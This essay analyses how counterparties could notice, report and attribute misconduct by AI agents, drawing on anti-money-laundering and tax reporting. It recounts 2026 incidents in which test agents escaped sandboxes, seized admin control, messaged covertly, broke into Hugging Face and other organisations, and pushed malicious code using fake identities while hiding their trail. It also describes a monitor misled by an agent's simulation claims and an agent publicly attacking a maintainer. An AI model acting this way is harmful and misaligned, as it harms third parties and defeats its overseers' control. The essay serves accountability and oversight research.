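Banks may file so many reports because they are fined for staying silent but not for reporting an innocent customer. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Előd Takáts, 2006) models this. In the model, a bank examines a transfer and receives a high or low signal about whether it is money laundering. The bank then decides whether to report the transfer, but a short report can't convey how suspicious it looked. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, and decides how hard to investigate. If the government later proves that an unreported transfer was money laundering, it fines the bank.

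Suppose that 1% of transfers are money laundering and that the signal is right 90% of the time. After a high signal, the probability of money laundering is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 8.3%

After a low signal, the probability is about 0.11%. If the bank reports only transfers with a high signal, each report is a useful lead because it raises the government's estimate from 1% to 8.3%.

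In this example, filing a report costs the bank $50, and the government discovers 10% of the money laundering that the bank fails to report. Both figures are invented. The bank will report a transfer if the expected fine for silence is more than $50. For a transfer with a high signal, the expected fine is 0.083 × 0.1 times the fine, so any fine above about $6,000 is enough. For a transfer with a low signal, the fine has to exceed about $446,000. If the fine is between those two amounts, the bank reports only the suspicious transfers. If the fine is larger, the bank reports everything, and the government learns nothing new from a report.

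The fines that Takáts lists ranged from $24 million to $50 million, though they punished failures across a bank's business rather than a failure to report one transfer. He proposes lowering the fines and perhaps charging the bank a fee for each report, because every needless report makes the others less informative. The fines can't be too low, since in the full model they also give the bank its reason to monitor transfers.

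As evidence, Takáts points out that American fines and reports had risen while prosecutions for money laundering fell. Other changes in those years could also explain this. By contrast, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) found in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* that Italian banks filed more reports after an inspection, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Both findings could be right, because an inspector can examine how a bank chooses what to report, whereas the fine in the model depends only on whether the bank failed to report.

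American officials now share some of Takáts's concern. JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* describes guidance that narrows the cases in which a bank must file a report, and quotes a Treasury official who warned against "overwhelming the system with noise."

AI agents could make the problem worse by making reports cheaper. If software cut the cost of a report from $50 to 5 cents, a fine of $446, rather than $446,000, would be enough to make the bank in this example report everything. Thomson Reuters already expects AI agents to cause a surge in suspicious activity reports. A law that fined an agent's counterparties for failing to report misconduct would probably have the same effect, with the counterparties' software reporting every agent it dealt with.

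Routine records avoid this problem because the reporter makes no judgement. As Takáts notes, an authority can check afterwards whether a bank filed a report that a fixed rule required, but it can't reconstruct how suspicious a transfer looked at the time. However, people learn fixed rules and avoid triggering them. Reports based on suspicion can catch what routine records then miss. GAO cites more than 500,000 suspicious activity reports in 2023 about customers who seemed to be splitting up cash transactions to stay below the $10,000 threshold.

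### From a harmful act to a finding

For an accusation to expose an agent, four things have to happen. Someone must notice the harmful act, report it, attribute it to the right agent and prove it. If each share counts only the acts that got through the previous step, the share of harmful acts that end in a finding is

noticed × reported × attributed × proved

If each of four links works 80% of the time, the system catches only about 41% of the misconduct (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41) and misses the rest. Perfecting one link raises the share caught only to 51%.

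The break-even condition for tax evasion also applies to an operator that cares only about money. If the detection probability is 0.41 and the penalty is half the gain, on top of repaying the gain, the operator expects to lose about 61 cents for each dollar gained through misconduct, so misconduct still pays. The penalty would have to reach about 144% of the gain to remove the profit. Under less generous assumptions, counterparties notice 30% of harmful acts and report 10% of those, while the other two links stay at 0.8. Then just under 2% of acts end in a finding, and the penalty would have to be about 51 times the gain.

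With a routine record, the first two links become whether the misconduct alters a field that both sides must report and whether the supplier files the record. The supplier doesn't have to notice anything wrong or decide whether to complain. If an order is missing from the hotel's log, both shares could be close to 1. For the lie about the rival's offer, the first share is zero, so the product is zero regardless of the other links. An average across all kinds of misconduct would hide this difference.

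Only the last link has experimental figures for AI agents. When victims in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town could file a report from anywhere, the signed shared record proved 92% of reports, while witnesses alone proved 42%. With each of the other three links at 0.8, 47% of cases would end in a finding with the record and 22% with witnesses alone. The size of the gap partly reflects the experiment's design, because the researchers used New South Wales police figures as realistic rates of proof without such a record.

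### What the law provides

Three recent laws on reporting harm from AI rely mainly on self-reporting by developers and at most allow counterparties to make an accusation.

The EU's 2024 AI Act gives the main reporting duty to providers, the companies that put an AI system on the market under their own name. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must report a serious incident to a national authority within 15 days of learning about it, and sooner in the worst cases. A serious incident means death or serious harm to someone's health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A deployer, the Act's term for an operator, must tell the provider immediately and then the authorities.

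These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, under the Act's original timetable. They may start later, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring. Since August 2, 2025, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents.

A counterparty can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85, which gives this right to any person or company with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act. The right was also originally due to start on August 2, 2026. The linen supplier might be able to complain if the hotel's agent had posed as a human buyer, since the Act requires AI systems that deal directly with people to make clear that they are AI. It probably couldn't complain about the invented $35 offer, because a lie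 about a price is normally a matter for contract law. The purchasing agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the duty to report serious incidents would not cover it.

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of frontier models (defined as those trained with a very large amount of computation) to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The Office must also provide a channel for the public to report critical safety incidents, and a counterparty could use it.

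However, the definition leaves out almost everything a counterparty is likely to see. It covers deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control over a model, catastrophic harm (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage), and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. On the form, the reporter gives the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies, and so has to make the case that something serious went wrong.

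New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, much less time than California allows, but it puts no duty on the people and firms that deal with their models.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Alan Chan and colleagues, comes closer to what a counterparty would need. It proposes shared systems for agents that include incident reporting, identifiers for agents and ways to undo what an agent has done. In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' summary of the argument, aligning an agent with its owner's wishes can't reassure the other parties it deals with, so systems outside any one agent must mediate between them. An incident report is still an accusation, since somebody has to recognise an incident before reporting it. To catch Friday's linen order, such a system would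 also have to collect routine records from both sides.

### Cost and privacy

Financial firms complain about the cost of reporting. According to Orrick (2026), Republicans in the US House of Representatives put the annual cost of complying with the main anti-money-laundering law at $59 billion in a letter asking FinCEN to raise the reporting thresholds. That figure covers much more than filing forms. GAO used FinCEN's estimate to calculate an average cost of $3.40 per cash report, while several banks and credit unions put it at $10 to $81. A cost of $3.40 would hardly matter on a linen order worth $14,400, but it would be out of proportion to the many small purchases an agent might make in a day.

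Filing the records could still be costly even if software did it. Banks already automate much of the work on cash reports, but they still pay people to collect missing details and check the forms. One bank told GAO that a branch manager's review alone can take 45 minutes. A dealing between two agents starts out in digital form, which should remove some of this labour. Good design would help too, since ESMA attributes reporting costs mainly to overlapping regimes, frequent rule changes and reconciliation, and less to the volume of data.

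A threshold would also save money. GAO estimates that raising the American threshold from $10,000 to $20,000 would have cut the number of cash reports in 2023 by 65%. But an agent can split a large order into small ones more easily than a person can make several trips to the bank, so the register would have to add up orders between the same parties.

When GAO asked 13 banks and credit unions which change would reduce their burden most, seven wanted to replace cash reports with suspicious activity reports. The other six preferred to send FinCEN data on all their cash transactions, without preparing reports. The second preference suggests that sending everything can be less burdensome for a firm than sending a selection, because nobody has to decide what to include. Sending everything would also give the government far more information about people who have done nothing wrong.

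The main privacy objection is that if people use agents to shop, book doctors' appointments and look for lawyers, a record of each dealing would describe much of their lives. A W-2 reveals only a few yearly figures about one job. The 2021 plan for banks to report only the yearly flows through an account met strong resistance, and a register of agents' dealings would be far more intrusive. Reporting only accusations would expose fewer people, but an accusation can do more damage to each. Takáts mentions that a bank wrongly reported Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate, for money laundering.

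A register could reduce the intrusion by covering only agents that act for businesses, or by collecting only totals. If the supplier reported $16,560 in sales to the hotel's agent for the year and the hotel reported $14,400 in purchases, the gap would still reveal the missing order. But the register would not record what the agent bought or when, so it couldn't be used to check whether the agent had permission for a particular purchase.

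The hotel and the supplier could instead each run their record of an order through a cryptographic hash function, which turns a text into a short code that changes completely if any character changes. They would send the register only this code and an order number. If the codes match, they reveal almost nothing about the order except that the two records agree. If the codes differ or one is missing, the register would request the full record from both sides. The two parties would have to include a shared secret number in the text they hash, because otherwise someone could work out a simple order by trying likely amounts.

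The drawback is that a rounding difference would make the hashes mismatch just as a hidden order would, and experience with derivatives suggests that trivial differences would be common, so the buyer and seller would have to agree on the exact wording of the record when they made the deal. Investigators also couldn't search the codes for an agent's past dealings, which is mainly how they use banks' reports today.

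## Who noticed first when agents misbehaved in 2026

Nobody has measured how often an agent's counterparties notice its misconduct. But for several incidents in 2026, the companies and people involved have published enough dates to show whether a counterparty or the operator found out first.

Most of these incidents began as security tests in which AI companies and a government institute told agents to break into practice targets. Some of the agents attacked parties outside the test. These parties were counterparties, like a hospital that reports wages, but they had to detect an intruder before they could report one.

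### Hugging Face found an intruder it could not name

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well an AI system can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the open internet, but some reached it, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their tasks, and broke in to look for them. OpenAI's later technical report dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to July 11–13.

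Hugging Face caught the intrusion within three days. The agents first obtained secret credentials from one of its servers at 04:38 UTC on Saturday, July 11, according to OpenAI's timeline. Their last recorded action came about 58 hours later, at 14:14 UTC on Monday, July 13, after Hugging Face's security team had cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

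Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to software that uses a language model to separate real threats from everyday alerts. The company could have reacted sooner. Several of its security tools had picked up signs of the attack but, according to noze, nobody raised the priority of those signs. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that serious alerts reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

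When Hugging Face made the attack public on July 16, it knew that a system of autonomous AI agents had carried it out. It did not know who operated the agents or which model they ran on, though it suspected either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or a downloaded model. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without naming anyone responsible.

The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that the intruder had come from its own test.

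OpenAI found out through a different attack. On July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in its research systems, where agents were by then attacking the company's own infrastructure. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found credentials for Hugging Face among files that agents had been keeping in an account on an outside storage service.

On July 20 OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel those credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its own investigation had shown that the attacker took them. Hugging Face's records also contained the name of one of OpenAI's servers and the same outside storage account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public the next day.

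On July 20, the two companies matched their evidence, and they connected the incidents within a day. No rule required them to do this. They did it because OpenAI needed a favour. Hugging Face had held some of the evidence for about a week. If somebody had recognised the server name earlier, OpenAI might have stopped its agents before they attacked its own systems on July 19.

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* raises the question whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's analysis. It probably would have, because the July 19 alert came from its own tool and OpenAI's responders found the stolen credentials before Hugging Face told them anything. Hugging Face's records turned a suspicion into near certainty. This account comes mainly from OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*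 (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers the agents' conduct from June 26 to July 13, so it does not include the days when OpenAI discovered the attack.

Hugging Face also had better evidence than most victims, who would have had only the traces on their own machines. While fighting off the attack, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' own logs from an outside server the agents had taken over. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes the company's count of about 17,600 recovered actions.

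Other victims seem to have noticed less. OpenAI confirmed that its models had got into accounts on four publicly available services and said it would notify the owners itself (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). This suggests that OpenAI found intrusions the owners had missed, though some owners may have known and kept quiet.

### OpenAI had warnings from May onwards

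OpenAI's staff saw its agents break rules well before anyone at Hugging Face had reason to worry. By May 26, agents had found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory, a service OpenAI ran to supply them with software packages. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission and exchange messages with other agents. OpenAI continued the work that produced this behaviour.

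On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced them to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were passing messages through Artifactory. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents' activity then overloaded Artifactory, which went down late on July 4. The next day, responders investigating an alert found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, and reported the security flaw to the software's maker on July 6. OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7, and within about a day agents had reached the internet again.

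The clean-up had not dealt with the underlying behaviour. On July 20 responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI says that incident-response leaders had not grasped the significance of the messages in early July, and that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

OpenAI saw misbehaviour 46 days before the break-in at Hugging Face, but Hugging Face was the first to see the break-in itself. An advantage of the operator's records is that they can show an agent preparing to do harm before any outsider has something to complain about. A report from Hugging Face could not have helped on June 27, two weeks before the agents got into its production systems.

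On May 26, some agents found six user tokens for Hugging Face's website, which work like passwords, that people had left exposed on the internet. The agents used them to create a repository and small web applications on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion. The requests presumably looked to Hugging Face like ordinary activity by the tokens' owners, much as the invented $35 offer looked to the linen supplier like ordinary haggling.

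OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, which checks the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI built this monitoring after learning what to look for. The June 27 alert also reached people who could have stopped the run, but they decided not to.

### A maintainer turned down malicious code

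The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. In late July it gave agents a practice network to break into, deliberately left them connected to the internet, and had the developers' filters against cyberattacks switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

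The most serious actions came from a Mythos 5 agent that tried to add malicious code to a public software project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The agent created several fake identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. A member of the public also suspected the code and opened it only in an isolated environment.

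These two people noticed something was wrong, but AISI did not hear about it from them. When someone publicly challenged the proposed change, they addressed the agent, the only party they could see. The agent then edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under another identity.

AISI learned of the conduct on the morning of July 28, three days after it began. Its security monitoring had flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert. It then searched all 122 runs with software and by hand, told GitHub and other affected parties what had happened, and worked with GitHub to notify the users the agents had contacted.

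The order of events is not certain to the hour, but the agent was still running when it responded to the public challenge. Somebody outside AISI had therefore become suspicious before AISI shut the agent down, and quite possibly before the alert.

AISI was also somewhat lucky that the agent used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions, because using Tor set off the alert. No monitor checked the test itself for deception or attacks on outsiders. An agent that did the same things over an ordinary connection might have continued for longer.

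The maintainer's refusal protected his project but produced no report that anyone else could use, so the fake account could still try other projects. For third-party reporting to help, the maintainer would have needed somewhere to send his suspicion and a way to connect the account to AISI.

### Break-ins that Anthropic's victims had missed

Anthropic started looking for similar incidents on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search, which covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents in which its Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April.

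An outside company had built the tests. Their instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the outside company had noticed.

On July 27 Anthropic notified the three organisations. The two it reached had not detected the activity or contacted Anthropic, which was still trying to reach the third. Elsewhere in the same post, Anthropic writes that the affected organisations had not detected anything, without limiting the claim to those two. It could hardly have known this about an organisation it had yet to reach, so the firm finding is that both organisations it reached had missed the break-ins.

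In one of the break-ins, Claude obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, it uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package in about an hour. One was a security company's malware scanner, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.

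PyPI's automatic security checks removed the package without needing to identify who had uploaded it. Anthropic told PyPI's team about the incident only after finding it in its own files. As with the maintainer on GitHub, an outsider dealt with the immediate problem, but the operator did not learn of it at the time.

In August Anthropic discovered that its first search had missed some transcripts. They contained a fourth incident from January, about seven months earlier, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's September assessment, the company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including records of training and of tests unrelated to security. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no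 others as serious. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected.

Anthropic already had the evidence in its logs, but it didn't read them properly until another company's embarrassment gave it a reason to. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards.

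Anthropic's reason for searching may trace back partly to a counterparty, Hugging Face, which was one of the victims. Hugging Face published its account on July 16, OpenAI admitted responsibility on July 21, and Anthropic began its search on July 23. OpenAI might have disclosed the incident anyway, but Hugging Face's public complaint may have helped uncover break-ins that other, unrelated victims had failed to notice.

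An operator's log can also mislead the people or programs that read it. Anthropic tested whether a new monitor that reads the models' reasoning after the fact would have caught the incidents. The monitor missed the PyPI incident because Claude's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led it to conclude that no real harm was occurring. PyPI's records would not have had this problem, because they contained the package and none of the reasoning behind it.

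Anthropic also revised its own account of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model's conduct departs from what its developer intends. In September it wrote that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed, and that the models had behaved recklessly and interpreted the evidence in a biased way. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but the first version was more favorable to its models, as one might expect from self-reporting.

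By September Anthropic had also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR is to have wide access to transcripts and employees for at least eight weeks. Before that investigation, Anthropic had said that the organisations noticed nothing. The organisations themselves would be best placed to confirm this.

### A public complaint about an agent in ordinary use

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a code change to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project wanted a person behind each contribution. The agent then published a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of prejudice against AI.

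Shambaugh described the episode on his own blog within days. The agent's operator came forward anonymously later that month. Nobody had tested this agent's hacking skills or switched off its safeguards for an experiment, so the case is more relevant to everyday use than the break-ins.

It was also about as easy to notice as misconduct can be. The agent named Shambaugh in public, and its website made clear that it was an AI agent, so he did not have to compare any records to know that it had wronged him. The linen supplier would have to, because the lie it hears about a rival's price is plausible. Even so, there was no authority Shambaugh could report the agent to, and he could not find out for himself who was responsible.

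Counterparties can use software to notice some kinds of misconduct faster than people would. Datadog, which sells monitoring tools, uses language models to check about 10,000 proposed changes to its code each week. When an agent tried to slip malicious changes into its public projects, the first alert came a few seconds after the first attempt, according to sysdesign-wiki's *When an AI agent came knocking* (2026). This was a deliberate attack, so the agent was presumably doing what its operator wanted, and only the counterparty could be expected to report it.

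### The cases compared

| Case | When it happened | When a counterparty noticed | When the operator noticed | How the news travelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | July 11–13 | By July 13 | Rule-breaking from May; its role in the break-in on July 20 | Hugging Face told the public and law enforcement; OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face about credentials |
| Agents tested by AISI | July 25–28 | While the agent was still running | July 28 | AISI told GitHub and others affected |
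| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | Not at the two organisations reached; PyPI removed a package after about an hour | July 24 | Anthropic told those affected |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | Unknown | August | Anthropic told those affected |
| The agent and the matplotlib maintainer | February | Almost at once | Unknown | The maintainer told the public |

Counterparties noticed the misbehavior early in several of these cases, but their complaints did not start the operator's own investigation in any of the security tests. Hugging Face did not know whom to complain to, the maintainer on GitHub could object only to a fake account, and PyPI just deleted the package. Of the four steps of noticing, reporting, attributing and proving misbehavior, these cases often completed the first and failed at the second or third.

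Five cases are too few to establish a general rate, and four of them came from tests in which the operators had told agents to hack something and removed safeguards that customers' agents normally have. OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to compromise systems during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Ordinary agents will therefore probably break into other people's systems much less often than the agents in these tests.

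When agents misbehave in quieter ways, such as lying in a negotiation, both the organizations running them and the outsiders they deal with may be slower to notice. Hugging Face has a security team and tools to search for intruders, but few suppliers employ anyone to check whether a buyer's agent is lying. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI kept detailed logs and had specialists to search them. A hotel that runs a purchasing agent might have neither, and if the agent got it a good price, it might see little reason to investigate.

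The table also has a selection problem because it can include only incidents that someone discovered. It would also omit cases where a counterparty repelled an agent but took it for a human hacker. Anthropic's search is least affected by this problem because the company examined transcripts whether or not anyone had complained, just as the Danish audits covered people whom the tax authority had no reason to suspect.

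It yielded firm information about only two victims, neither of whom had noticed the break-in. But even if victims generally noticed half of such break-ins, two unrelated victims would both miss them a quarter of the time, so the true rate of noticing could be well above zero.

The search also covered mainly tests and training, not the dealings of agents that customers use. To estimate how much misbehavior counterparties miss in ordinary trade, researchers would have to sample these dealings at random, whether or not anyone had complained, and compare each agent's log with what the counterparty knew.

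## Tying a report to an agent and its operator

The IRS can match a W-2 to the right tax return because both carry the clerk's Social Security number. Companies have numbers too, and the IRS calls all of them taxpayer identification numbers. Hugging Face had no such identifier for the agents that broke into its systems in July, so it could report the break-in but not say whose agents were responsible.

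### When the number is missing or wrong

Suppose a restaurant hires the plumber for $5,000 of work. It asks for his taxpayer identification number, usually on Form W-9, and he certifies under penalty of perjury that the number is correct. If he gives no number, or one that doesn't have nine digits, the restaurant must withhold part of the payment for the IRS. This is called backup withholding, and the IRS's *Backup withholding* page gives the current rate as 24%, or $1,200 here.

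A wrong number with nine digits takes longer to catch. The IRS's *Backup withholding “B” program* page explains that the agency compares the name and number on an information return with its own records and sends the payer a list of mismatches. If the restaurant finds that it copied the number correctly, it sends the plumber a notice and a new W-9 to sign. If he appears on a list again within three years, he has to provide a copy of his Social Security card or an IRS letter confirming the number instead. Many payers can also check names and numbers with the IRS before they file.

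The restaurant withholds from anyone without a valid number, so it doesn't have to judge whether the plumber is hiding income. He can claim the $1,200 as a credit on his tax return, so it isn't a fine, but he has to identify himself and file to do that. Withholding causes some delay for an honest plumber, but one who stays anonymous loses the money.

### The instance, the model and the operator

A taxpayer is a single person or company, but a report about an agent may have to identify up to three things: the running instance, the model and the operator. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an instance as a user together with a history of interaction, which is roughly a single chat session.

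In the linen example, the register needs the operator's identity to match Friday's order, because it compares the supplier's record with the hotel's. If a malicious web page hijacked the agent, identifying the instance matters more, since the hotel's other agents may be working properly. If the model tends to invent rival offers wherever it is used, its developer needs to see complaints from the suppliers of many hotels together.

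Identifying the model, the instance or the operator often doesn't identify the other two. Thousands of operators may use the same model. An instance may stop running when its task ends, long before a supplier discovers that it lied. It may also have given part of the work to other agents that run on other companies' models. If an agent uses a purchasing manager's account, the supplier sees her name and can't tell whether she or the software placed the order.

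A register could record the three separately. *AICID* (2026), a proposal for identifying AI systems that contribute to scientific papers, does part of this with separate fields for the agent, the model and its version, and the human operator. But *AI Identity* (2026) finds that no technical standard covers the whole process of delegating a task to an agent.

### Identifiers from the company that hosts the model

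In the 2024 proposal by Chan and colleagues, the identifiers would come from the host, the company that runs the model for users and often its developer. When the hotel starts a session, the host creates an identifier with one part for the AI system and another for the instance. The agent sends it with every request to the supplier. The identifier links to documentation about the system, a list of past incidents, and the identifiers of any agents that created the agent or that it created. If the supplier complains, the host can find the session and shut it down.

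With digital signatures, the supplier could check that the host issued the identifier and that nobody altered it on the way. To stop a dishonest agent from copying another agent's identifier, the system would also need a verifiable link between the identifier and what the agent sends. The supplier could not check whether the information linked to the identifier was accurate. It also might not learn the hotel's name, so it would depend on the host to act against a paying customer.

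Users could get around the scheme by copying the contents of a session into a new one, which would break the link between the two sessions. They could also combine two hosted models in a program of their own, so that neither host saw the whole agent, or run a model on their own machines, where no host would issue an identifier.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds a step called identity binding, which verifies a person or company and links them to the agent. The name need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and disclose it when there was good reason, much as internet providers can identify a customer in a criminal investigation. Similarly, a witness can report a licence plate without knowing who owns the car. For a register of agents, the supplier could submit only the agent's identifier, and the register could look up the operator.

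### Signed requests

Some agents already sign their requests to websites. In a protocol called Web Bot Auth, the agent's provider publishes a public key at a web address and keeps the matching private key secret. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the public key's address. The supplier's website fetches the public key to check the signature.

In a draft of the protocol, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Meunier and Major (2026) explain that a valid signature proves only that someone with a key published at that address signed the message. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. If the hotel used ChatGPT's agent, the supplier could confirm that the request came from OpenAI's product, but not that the hotel was using it. According to *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), an ordinary script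 can also use an agent's authenticated identity, so the signature doesn't even prove that an AI model took part.

The protocol also does not require the signature to cover the body of a request, where the agent might write about a rival's $35 offer. If the body is left out, the signature would prove that the agent contacted the supplier, but not what it wrote. To prevent this, a register would have to require the agent to sign a hash of the text as well.

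Few agents sign their requests yet. Of the 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, only ChatGPT Agent did, while six used browser-like labels and home or local internet addresses that made them look like human visitors.

### Payment credentials

A payment can sometimes identify an operator when the request does not. If the hotel's agent pays by bank card, the bank knows whose account it is, because the law requires banks to verify their customers. The supplier can see that the payment went through, and an investigator can ask the bank for the name. The payment alone doesn't show which of the hotel's agents made the purchase, or whether an agent made it.

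Cryptocurrency payments may not identify anyone. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that people can create accounts and transfer funds without registering or identifying themselves. This affects x402, a protocol launched in May 2025 that lets software pay for data and services with stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value. Several agents can also share a wallet, so Xiong and colleagues had to leave out payments to shared wallets when they tried to work out how much individual agents had earned through x402.

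Payment credentials are therefore most useful for ordinary purchases from verified accounts. They are no help with a break-in, where nobody pays.

### Public registries

No one vets the identities in ERC-8004, the blockchain standard with public registries of agents. Anyone can create an entry by paying a small transaction fee. The entry is a digital token that belongs to a wallet and can link to a file describing the agent. A counterparty can check which wallet controls the entry and read the file, but it can't tell who owns the wallet. The owner can also transfer the token, so a buyer could acquire an agent's good ratings without having earned them.

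Many of the more than 170,000 registrations that Xiong and colleagues counted were placeholders. On the Ethereum blockchain, 53% of entries never linked to a description, compared with 37% on Base and 9% on BNB Smart Chain. BNB Smart Chain's low figure is misleading, because about 83% of its entries had a valid file but only 4% also listed a service that the agent offered.

The wallet that registers an agent may not belong to its operator. An account associated with the Nookplot platform received 6,975 new entries on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. A counterparty that checked only the original registration would have traced all of these agents to Nookplot.

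The ratings are poor evidence about the agents. Reviewers can enter almost any number, and the software averages them all. Some reviewers using the label "review" rated on a scale of 0 to 5, and others on a scale of 0 to 100. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one more rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers wrote all 29,444 ratings. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had made the kind of transfer that x402 payments in the main dollar stablecoin require.

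The estimates of sock puppets are less certain. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets' funds traced back to the same source. This test could wrongly link strangers who withdrew funds from the same exchange, unless it excludes exchanges' wallets. However, the reviewers' repeated scores and labels do suggest automation. Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting the influence of each person or group rather than each wallet, which would again require a way to tell who is behind a wallet.

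### When an agent can drop its name

A bad rating does little harm to an agent that can return under a new name. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that handles customers' money for a fee. In each period, the agent can either do the work honestly or steal some of the money, lose its reputation and start again. A better reputation brings more business, which gives the agent more to lose by cheating but also more to steal.

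The condition for honesty is simplest when reputation changes so slowly that we can treat the amount of business as constant. Suppose that

- v is the money customers entrust to the agent each month
- f is the share it earns as a fee
- s is the share it could steal
- β is the value today of a dollar next month
- R is the cost of starting again
- N is the value today of what it would earn under new names.

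Honest business is worth fv + βfv + β²fv and so on, which adds up to fv / (1 − β). The agent therefore does at least as well by staying honest if

fv / (1 − β) ≥ sv − R + N

Gatta and colleagues use a fee of 6% and assume that the agent can steal 70%. If we set the largest possible business at $10,000 a month, their baseline also implies that starting again costs $500 and that a newcomer gets $100 of business a month.

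| Business per month | β | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating and starting again |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | 0.90 | $2,400 | $2,354 |
| $10,000 | 0.90 | $6,000 | $6,554 |
| $10,000 | 0.95 | $12,000 | $6,614 |

If β is 0.90, the agent stays honest until its business passes about $4,460 a month, then cheats. Customers who trusted it because of its good record on small jobs would lose their money on a large one. If β is 0.95, future fees are worth enough to keep it honest.

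New names can be free without making cheating worthwhile, as long as customers are cautious with newcomers. If R is zero and β is 0.95, an agent that steals once and then cheats under a new name every month makes $8,330, less than the $12,000 it would make from honest work. But if newcomers get more than about $376 of business a month, cheating pays better. Caution protects customers, but it also means that honest newcomers have to start with very little business.

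Customers could also demand a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats. Like backup withholding, this secures money from someone who may be hard to find later. In the second row of the table, a deposit of about $554 would remove the gain from cheating if tying up the money cost the agent nothing. Gatta and colleagues find that when tying up the money does have a cost, larger deposits can lead honest agents to put less effort into their work.

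These figures illustrate the model and don't come from real markets. The model applies only where theft damages the agent's reputation, so it doesn't cover the purchasing agent's lie, which the supplier may never discover. A permanent name would not help if the lie stayed hidden. When customers do notice misconduct, linking each new name to the same operator would make its old record harder to escape. The plumber already can't get rid of a tax debt by asking for a new number. A company could still close and reopen under another name, but that is more trouble than creating a wallet.

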